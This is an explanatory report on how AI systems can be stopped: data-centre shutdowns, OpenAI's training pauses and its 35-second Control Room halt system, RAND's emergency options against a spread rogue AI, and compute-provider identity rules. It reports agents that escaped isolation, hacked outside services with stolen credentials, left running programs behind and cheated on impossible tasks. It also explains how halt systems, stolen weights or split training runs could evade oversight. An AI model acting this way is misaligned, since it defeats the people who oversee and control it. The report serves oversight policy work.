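Ending a program may not be enough. Cloud software often restarts programs that stop unexpectedly, because most of them have crashed, so staff also have to cancel the instruction that keeps the program running. Other programs that an agent has started can keep running after it stops. OpenAI's staff had to shut down six such programs in July 2026.

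Credentials are the passwords and keys that let a program use other systems. If an agent depends on a model hosted by another company, that company can stop the agent by rejecting its key. Otherwise, withdrawing credentials limits what the agent can reach but leaves it running. Some temporary credentials also remain valid until they expire, which can take hours.

Isolating the network is often a sensible early step because it limits the harm and preserves evidence. Cutting the power erases a machine's working memory, which may hold the only record of what an agent was doing. But isolation is easy to get wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them" before the Hugging Face attack.

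### Why cutting the grid supply is not enough

An electricity company can disconnect a data centre from the grid, but batteries and then generators will usually keep the computers running. Many of the Virginia data centres that disconnected from the grid in July 2024 stayed on backup power for hours. Generators can run for as long as they have fuel, and the owner can order more.

To stop the computers, someone has to disconnect the backup supply as well as the mains. The fire service did this at AWS's site in the UAE in March 2026 by cutting power to the building and its generators. Staff can also open the switches between the batteries and the racks. Some server rooms have an emergency power-off button that does this in one step. Many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, so opening a single switch may not turn them off.

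Some AI sites would be easier than others to shut down from outside. The GPUs at Microsoft's site near Atlanta have no backup batteries or generators, so they would lose power if the grid connection were cut. A site with its own gas turbines might be able to run without the grid.

Building-management software can operate many of these switches remotely, which is convenient. But an AI system could break into that software, so a site also needs switches that people can work by hand.

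### Why restarting can take longer than stopping

One person can switch off a room full of servers in seconds. To bring its services back, staff have to restore power, cooling, network connections, storage and login systems, often in a particular order. Databases that lost power while saving data may need repairs, and some old equipment will not start again. At Daejeon, most of the systems the fire had not damaged were still unavailable on the thirteenth day.

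AI services have similar dependencies. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage one November morning that began with database maintenance. Two copies of the database failed together, and the service that checks users' identities depended on them. At worst, 75 per cent of ChatGPT requests failed. Engineers could not revive the copies or start replacements in other regions. About three and a half hours after the outage began, they and their service provider started two new copies in the same region. After a deliberate shutdown, a developer might have its models ready but find that nobody could log in.

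Restarting after an intrusion is slower because staff could also restart the problem. When OpenAI resumed its security tests in July 2026, agents were back on the internet within about a day. The company was more careful after it learned of the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused research runs in which its frontier (most advanced) models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided separately whether each workload could safely resume. About four weeks later, many workloads for its upcoming Astra models were still waiting to move to a more secure environment.

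A long pause in training is expensive but rarely dangerous. A sudden stop loses only the work since the developer last saved a copy of the model. If 100,000 chips stood idle for two weeks, the cost at $2 per chip-hour would be about $67 million. That is less than half a per cent of the $15 billion in the earlier example, where the shutdown also stopped essential services.

### OpenAI's two pauses

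On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller runs and tests continued. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The promise is voluntary, and OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are adequate. Its competitors did not have to stop either. Anthropic saw no need for a pause, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

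OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. A month earlier, the company had described its stronger network controls. Either those controls had a gap or OpenAI had not yet applied them to that model.

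OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

During the September pause, OpenAI also published a paper on documenting the safety of training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Staff would then need evidence to keep a run going, whereas in June they let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

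### How OpenAI stops a job within 35 seconds

In November 2026 the company described its halt system in OpenAI's *Control Room*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they alert staff or pause the job themselves.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
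3. The next time the job asks the model for more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If not, it refuses the request.
4. This software stores recent permissions for a short time, so a job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all these requests until Control Room is working again. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore cut off its own model. This rule applies to all OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. The rule suits research, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and money, but it would be riskier for an AI assistant that a hospital relied on. OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing the models it offers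 to the public.

The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay:

**Time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to act**

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The pause could therefore come about an hour after detection.

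Agents in the July attack took roughly 290 actions an hour, based on Hugging Face's count. At that rate, agents would take about three actions while Control Room stopped them, but nearly 300 while staff received and checked the alert. Stopping the July attack within an hour might still have prevented much of the damage, since the agents took several hours to spread from a single worker to whole clusters.

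OpenAI estimates that better monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Automatic pauses save time but will sometimes stop harmless work.

Control Room also cannot carry out a full shutdown alone. It stops a model's output, but staff still have to find any programs and accounts the agent has created. If an agent stole a model's weights and ran them with its own software, that copy would not need Control Room's permission to run.

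### Microsoft's draft code

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. In the draft, Microsoft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. Its models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if they could only complete it by working around the rules.

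The rule about failing tasks addresses a real problem, because OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat when given impossible tasks. But as of September, Microsoft had not used the code in training and expected a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Training a model to accept shutdown would be useful wherever the model runs, including places that no central halt system can reach. But the training might fail, and a developer might not find out until an emergency. Control Room does not need the model's cooperation, but it works only on computers connected to it.

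### Who has tested these controls?

OpenAI has done most of the testing itself. It uses its own models to attack its research environment and look for gaps, and the 35-second figure also comes from OpenAI. Its two pauses are good evidence that it can stop a large amount of research when its managers decide to.

Outside researchers have started to examine some of OpenAI's safeguards. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups that will evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. No outside test of Control Room appears to have been published.

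A useful test would simulate a breach by an AI agent without warning the staff on duty. Testers would measure the time from the agent's first forbidden action to its last and check whether staff found every program it had left behind. A company could also shut down a whole AI site and time the restart, but no company appears to have published such a test.

### When the copies run at many companies

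Even the July incident affected several companies. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked four other services, which the company did not name. OpenAI could still stop all the agents because their models ran on chips it controlled.

That would not be possible if the models themselves had spread. Suppose each company with a copy has a 95 per cent chance of stopping it in time, independently of the others. The chance that every company succeeds is then about 60 per cent for 10 companies and 8 per cent for 50.

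An AI system could recover from a shutdown if even a few copies survived. If the number of copies doubled every week, removing 90 per cent of them would set the system back by a little over three weeks. That might be enough time to find the rest, but only if people used the time well and the copies did not change how they hid.

### Three options for a worldwide emergency

In a paper for RAND, Vermeer considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. In this scenario, the United States has to act quickly and alone. Vermeer therefore leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and examines three options that might have worldwide reach.

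#### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and electronic equipment. The strongest pulses reach about 50,000 volts per metre at ground level. A pulse that strong would produce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy some small components.

Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, so the same wire would receive roughly 50 volts. Data centres might therefore survive better than the long power lines that supply them. Many could then keep running on their generators while the homes and hospitals around them lost power.

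Each explosion would also cover a limited area, with the pulse exceeding 75 per cent of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time because each one changes the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next pulse.

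Vermeer concludes that this could work only under four conditions:

- the pulses would do enough damage to the equipment the AI needs;
- the United States would have enough suitable weapons and ways to deliver them;
- the attack would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and fight back;
- other nuclear powers would not mistake it for an attack on them and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If officials knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power to them with far less harm.

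#### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The internet is a collection of about 200,000 networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If the largest networks all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need to control nearly all of these networks, and most of them are probably abroad. Other networks might also detect the change and reverse it automatically.

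The domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, may be an easier target. It has 13 root servers at the top, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 installations worldwide. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the root servers were switched off, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because many computers keep copies of directory entries. A capable AI could store the numeric addresses it needed and avoid using the directory.

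People could also disconnect the cables. More than 1,000 internet exchange points connect networks, and over 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would continue over large companies' private cables and by satellite. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement.

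Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove every copy and organise that work without the internet. Banks, public safety services and some industrial control systems would be disrupted in the meantime.

#### Using AI against AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing capacity the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

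Both would need to break into computers at least as well as the rogue AI did. Digital vermin would also have to keep changing to survive its countermeasures. A built-in off switch would let people remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. The vermin could also slow down the computers that hospitals and emergency workers needed.

The main difficulty with hunter/killer AI is controlling it. A tightly restricted one might lose to an opponent without such restrictions, but one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI. Its big advantage would be that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing. But a pulse or a general shutdown could disable the computers it needed, so it would be hard to combine with either.

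Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Combining several methods might help, with the nuclear option as a last resort, though even that might fail. Vermeer therefore puts more weight on preventing such an emergency and agreeing plans with other countries in advance.

The paper's assumptions make the problem especially hard. A real AI system might not be able to survive without human maintenance or build its own routes across a broken internet. Large models also need powerful chips, many of which are in data centres with known owners. If those owners and their governments had agreed on a procedure beforehand, they could stop many copies of a model without damaging the rest of the internet. This would work less well against a small model that could run on a single chip, or in a country whose government refused to take part.

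### Preparing before an emergency

In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined the preparation that would make local shutdowns faster. They found that governments and developers had no shared way to recognise a loss of control and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

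Their recommendations cover three stages of an emergency:

- **Detection:** Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it. Governments should also share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing.
- **Escalation:** Developers should decide in advance who must be told and when to act, and practise regularly. Governments should consider compulsory incident reports and protect employees who raise concerns.
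- **Containment:** Developers should prepare measures that they can use quickly and adapt to different incidents. Governments should help to protect model weights from theft.

OpenAI's experience a year later supports the advice on escalation, since its staff let a test continue after an alert. The 30-minute rule OpenAI then introduced is the kind of threshold the researchers wanted, because it requires staff to pause when they are unsure. However, the rule applies only to OpenAI, and a warning that leads to a pause there might lead to no action at a developer with a much higher threshold.

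### Which emergencies could people stop in time?

The easiest case is a research model that runs on one company's computers and has not copied itself elsewhere. The company can stop it without disrupting essential services, so it can act even on weak evidence. OpenAI had this opportunity in May and June 2026.

A model in public use is harder to withdraw, even if its developer controls every copy. The developer could probably stop it within minutes or hours, but customers without a backup would lose their service. Most of the delay would come from deciding whether to accept that harm, especially if officials and the company disagreed.

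If copies of an AI had spread to a few companies that were willing to help stop them, people might still succeed over several days. They would need a reliable way to recognise the copies and would have to keep searching after the first shutdown. Success would depend heavily on how fast the copies spread, which nobody has measured outside a laboratory.

No known method would reliably stop a capable AI system that could run on ordinary hardware and had spread to many countries, including some whose governments would not cooperate. Officials could slow it down and protect the most important services. Their best chance of stopping it would have been earlier, while its copies were still on computers that one company could switch off.

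## What could compute providers be required to know and report about their customers?

An AI system is easiest to stop when people know which computers it is using and who is paying for them. Compute providers already know much of this, because they charge customers by the chip and the hour. In 2024 the US government proposed requiring cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large AI training runs, but it does not appear to have finalised the rule. A narrower rule, meant mainly to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, became binding in November 2026.

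### Four roles for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do when they check customers and report suspicious payments. The proposal concerns only the few customers that use enough computing to build or run the most advanced models. Providers would have four roles:

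| Role | What the provider would do | What it already has | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft and sabotage | Guards, firewalls, software updates, barriers between customers | Defences against well-funded attackers, such as foreign states |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who used which chips, and for how long | Names, payment details, internet addresses, chip types and hours | Common rules on what to keep |
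| Verifier | Check who customers are and whether their work matches what they declare | Power and network readings and, at some providers, how busy each chip is | Proof of who owns the customer, declarations of planned work, reliable ways to recognise training |
| Enforcer | Limit or end access for customers that break the rules | The ability to suspend any account | Legal authority, clear criteria and an appeals process |

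Security matters because a developer may be unable to shut down a stolen model. Heim and colleagues think that good current protection would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Even if the building is secure, customers have to protect their own passwords and software.

A provider can keep records of who rents its machines without examining anyone's work. After an attack, investigators could use the records to find out who had rented the machines involved. The provider could keep the details private until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them.

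Verification gives the provider a more active role. If a developer declared that it was training several small models, the provider would compare this with the developer's use of chips and ask it to explain any mismatch. The provider might refer a serious mismatch to the regulator.

Some checks would require the provider to look inside the customer's programs, which its terms of service normally forbid. For example, the provider cannot tell from outside which data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a safety test. "Confidential computing" might eventually solve this by running the program in a sealed part of the chip, which issues a signed statement about one fact, such as a test result, without revealing anything else. These methods are not yet fully proven in everyday use.

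Enforcement has a similar limit, because a provider cannot pick out one dangerous model among a customer's programs unless it can see the code. It can suspend the customer's account under its own terms of service, without a government order, or it could instead reduce the number of chips the customer can use while someone investigates.

### What a bill reveals

The size of a training run is the total number of calculations, or operations, that the chips perform. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The time a run of this size takes is:

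**Days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × 86,400)**

Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical peak.

| Chips rented | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Share of the threshold reached in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years | 1% |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 104% |

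Each of these runs uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. A provider would probably notice a customer with a bill that large.

A provider can use a customer's bill to work out the most computing the customer could have done. If the customer rented 1,000 chips for a month, the provider can tell without investigating further that the customer did not use them to train a model above the threshold. If the customer rented 100,000 chips, it might have trained such a model, but it might instead have trained a hundred smaller ones or answered questions from millions of users.

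Even the upper limit depends on how efficiently the customer uses the chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 10^26 run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies roughly half as much useful work per chip as in the table. The provider can narrow the range by measuring how busy the chips are.

Other readings help distinguish training from ordinary use. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually stay busy at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet. Traffic to a model that serves the public rises and falls with its users' activity. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that providers often already collect such readings to improve their services.

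Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Researchers trained programs on readings from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the programs identified with 95 per cent accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job used. Doing this in a commercial data centre would be harder, because customers use more varied software and equipment. Errors would also matter more. If five of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were reportable and its software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, the software would raise about 50 false alarms.

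The patterns have probably become less distinct since 2024, because reinforcement learning may look partly like training and partly like everyday use. Providers would have to keep updating their methods and, when the readings were unclear, ask customers what they were doing.

### How a customer could hide a training run

A developer could divide a training run of 10^26 operations among ten providers, using 10,000 chips at each. After 29 days, each provider would have supplied only a tenth of the threshold. The chips would have to exchange data over long distances, which would slow the training, but no single provider's bill would show the full size of the run.

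The developer could instead use three providers in turn, renting 100,000 chips from each for about ten days, so that each would see about a third of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers also record the rate of computing, since very few customers use 100,000 chips at once, even for a few days.

A customer could also hide a training run by splitting it into many small jobs under different names. The bills for a hundred accounts with 1,000 chips each would look unremarkable. But if all the chips were training one model, they would have to keep exchanging data, and the provider could see from its network that they were working together. Splitting the run across ten providers would make it harder to detect, because competing providers do not normally compare customer records. They would need a lawful way to do so without revealing trade secrets.

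Heim and colleagues argue that, for the most advanced models, it would be impractical to split computing among providers to stay below a reporting threshold. They assume that the threshold is slightly above the computing used for the largest existing models, and that each new generation needs about ten times as much. A developer would then need more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each one.

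This argument depends on keeping the threshold up to date. At the rate in the table, the 1.475 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could complete a 10^26 run in about two days. A run of that size is now much easier to place with two or three providers than it was in 2024. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports, but better training methods may let developers build dangerous models with fewer operations.

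### Know-your-customer proposals

A know-your-customer rule requires a business to establish who its customers are, and sometimes what they are doing. Banks have long had such duties to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar scheme for AI computing, an idea that Microsoft had also supported. They wanted the US government to:

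- set a threshold in total operations, which providers could work out from the chip-hours on their bills, and review it regularly;
- require providers to check identities, look for fraud, keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile;
- build up enough expertise in the Commerce Department to run the scheme;
- persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

Egan and Heim saw rented computing as easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can end a customer's access at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip after a foreign company has bought it. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, partly because it might push those customers to build or find computing elsewhere.

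#### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published its own plan, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The plan would require American companies that rent out basic computing and storage to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model that criminals or hostile states could use for cyberattacks.

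Providers would have to certify each year that they had reviewed their identity checks, and could face civil or criminal penalties for breaking the rule, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2024). A provider with a good programme for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The Commerce Department could also restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in countries where many people misused American cloud services.

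The rule would not require checks on American customers. Biden's 2023 order made American developers report their own large training runs, but did not say how the government would verify the reports. Heim and colleagues suggested that compute providers could verify them from usage records.

The rule does not appear to have been finalised since consultation closed in April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, records no later step. Another tracker entry, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

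The AI part of the rule has also lost much of its legal basis, because it rested on Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce might still be able to introduce them. It would probably need a new order or law to require the reports on AI training.

#### The Homeland Security framework

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. The department advised cloud and compute providers to vet their suppliers, control access to their systems and protect their data centres physically. It also advised them to monitor for unusual activity and have a clear process for reporting anything suspicious or harmful.

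Monitoring for unusual activity could catch an AI agent that uses too little computing to reach any training threshold. But the framework imposed no duties or penalties. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the AI board that had helped develop the framework. It is unclear whether the department still uses the framework, though companies can still follow its advice.

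### Rules on remote access to chips

American export rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. The Commerce Department had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, which is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to such chips.

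A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Commerce's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main requirements:

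1. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies.
2. The rule covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
3. Computing is significant above a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles.
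4. Data centres that share work through a network count together towards the limit.
5. A data centre that already provided this much computing to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the rate used earlier, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than the AI reporting threshold did.

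Large providers now have a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers and to add up the computing they sell to Chinese companies. The rule is less useful for detecting a dangerous AI system, because it depends on where a customer is based rather than what the customer's programs do. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so Commerce may change the limit or how it counts linked sites.

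The rule also leaves a gap within the United States. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that Chinese companies can still use Nvidia chips in data centres there, as both the Trump and Biden administrations have allowed.

In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to chips. In June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law.

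### Privacy and the cost to small companies

Identity checks create records that a government could misuse or a thief could steal. Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal would cover a few large companies, whose business records have less protection under European privacy law than personal data. Commerce's 2024 proposal is harder to defend on these grounds, because it would cover every foreign customer, including individuals.

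European courts have twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States. To reduce this problem, Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which could then share some information with the US government.

Usage records can also reveal a company's plans. For example, a sudden increase in chip use may show that a developer has begun training its next model. Providers could keep most of this information to themselves and report only when they had good reason to suspect a violation.

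The trade association SIIA warned that Commerce's proposal would raise costs, especially for small and medium-sized businesses, and that malicious customers might evade it. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal did not make clear which services it covered or what counted as an adequate check. It also argued that Commerce had misunderstood which companies have access to customers' information.

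The cost matters much less if the rule applies only to very large customers. A $100,000 background check would add less than 0.1 per cent to the price of the $139 million training run. But a small company with thousands of foreign customers, each paying $10 a month, might lose money if it had to check each one's identity documents. Many providers ask new customers only for an email address and a way to pay, according to comments Commerce received in 2021.

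### Customers who move abroad

Customers could avoid American rules by renting from foreign providers. American companies would then lose business, and the US government would know less about AI development than before. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University, supported the Commerce Department's identity checks but advised it to delay the reports on AI training until allied countries agreed to adopt similar rules.

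Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States could sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their own compute providers. This could work while other countries depend on American chips, but it would also encourage them to develop alternatives. A developer that wants 100,000 connected chips has few places to move to, while one that needs 100 could find them in many countries.

### Providers that compete with their customers

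Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and rent computing power to rival developers. A provider required to inspect its customers might learn when a rival was preparing a new model, or use a minor violation as an excuse to cut off the rival's access.

Providers already learn a good deal about their customers by billing them, so the duty could worsen this problem but would not create it. A regulator could limit the problem by specifying which readings to collect and who may see them. The provider could also refer suspected violations to the regulator instead of deciding on a penalty itself.

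Supervision is weaker still when the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Heim and colleagues propose outside inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases, because the company would otherwise be checking itself. They also suggest a register of advanced chips, which could help a government find large unreported sites.

### Agents that use little computing or stolen accounts

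Training thresholds would miss most of the AI agents described earlier. At the rate used above, a copy of a model running on eight chips would need about 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, but it could break into other companies' systems long before then. Training thresholds also don't count the computing used to run a finished model, even when many people or agents are using it.

An identity check also helps little if an agent uses somebody else's account. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face partly with real users' credentials, and ROME used chips its developers had already given it access to. In both cases, a provider that checked the account holder's identity would have found a legitimate customer.

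Identity checks could make it harder for an AI system to rent computing power on its own. Egan and Heim recommend checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, partly to stop an AI agent from acquiring computing power to copy itself. The agent might then need a human accomplice, a convincing false identity or a stolen account. AI tools can already help produce plausible false documents, so an online form and a photograph of a passport may not be enough.

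To catch stolen accounts, providers would need to look for changes in how each account is used. If an account has hosted a small shop's website for years and suddenly rents eight AI chips, the provider should call its owner. This check would be cheap and would not require reading the shop's data, but it would work less well for customers like METR, whose experiments regularly cause large increases in AI use.

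## Which laws make data centres and clouds more resilient?

Governments have two main ways to make data centres and clouds more resilient. They can regulate a data centre as critical infrastructure, like a power station, or they can supervise a cloud provider because banks and other regulated companies depend on it. The European Union does both, and Britain is about to. The United States has no general resilience law for clouds and leaves most requirements to each sector's regulators. Rules on backups and recovery could have shortened several of the large failures since 2022, but would probably have prevented few of them.

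### Britain's rules for data centres

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). The change gave their owners no new legal duties. In March 2026 the industry still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience, according to the UK government's *Data centres*. Ten operators earn 80 per cent of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity, so a regulator could cover much of the industry by supervising a few companies.

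The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add data centres to the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which already apply to energy, transport, water and health services. The rules would cover a data centre that serves other organisations if its computers can draw at least 1 MW, and one that serves only its owner if they can draw at least 10 MW.

These thresholds could miss important sites. The government's main example of why the law is needed comes from July 2022, when two data centres serving one NHS trust failed during a heatwave and three hospitals lost most of their clinical IT systems. If the trust ran those sites only for itself, they were probably far below 10 MW and would stay outside the data centre rules, although NHS trusts already have duties under the 2018 regulations.

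The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that a data centre's capacity was a "proxy" for its importance, and that the Bill's rules on critical suppliers would partly cover small but important sites, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed including any data centre whose failure would seriously affect the economy or society, whatever its size. Her proposal appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), but it is unclear whether the Lords adopted it.

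#### What operators would have to do

The communications regulator, Ofcom, would supervise data centres. The government first planned for Ofcom to share this job with the technology department, but MPs gave it to Ofcom alone in February 2026, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). Operators would have to:

- register with Ofcom within three months and report any change in their details within seven days;
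- take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks and keep their services running;
- report serious incidents and near misses, with a first notice within 24 hours of discovery and a full report within 72 hours;
- warn customers whom the incident has probably harmed.

The law firm Gowling WLG expects the required measures to include spare equipment and recovery plans, but the Bill does not set detailed standards. A later code of practice will have to specify details such as how long a site should be able to run without grid power.

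Ofcom could demand information, inspect sites, interview staff and order temporary security measures. The largest fine would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The percentage therefore sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above £425 million.

#### What the reports could achieve

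A report within 24 hours would come too late to help with many outages. AWS's Virginia outage, for example, lasted about 15 hours. Reports are more useful for warning other operators and finding recurring faults.

The current rules have produced few reports. Regulators received 13 in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, according to the Bill's official notes, which the Northern Ireland Assembly (2025) republished. One reason is that companies only have to report an incident if it significantly disrupts a service. Under the Bill, they would also have to report an intruder who has gained access but not yet caused any disruption. This could include an AI agent, if it is detected.

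Warnings to customers may not reach everyone who needs them. A colocation company knows which cloud provider rents its server hall, but not which hospitals use that cloud. Customers may also mistake a warning for a scam, especially if it tells them to change their passwords. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports a survey for the email company Exclaimer in which 46 per cent of British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer sells a product for this problem, but its advice to agree on a trusted channel in advance is sensible.

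#### Critical suppliers

Regulators could also place duties on a "critical supplier" to an essential service. The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* gives the example of a June 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, a laboratory company that tests samples for London hospitals. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations.

To designate a supplier, a regulator would have to find that:

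1. it directly supplies a company that the same regulator oversees;
2. it relies on computer systems to do so;
3. an incident affecting those systems could disrupt essential or digital services;
4. the disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life.

The regulator would also consider whether customers could get the service elsewhere and whether other rules already deal with the risk. The supplier could appeal to a tribunal.

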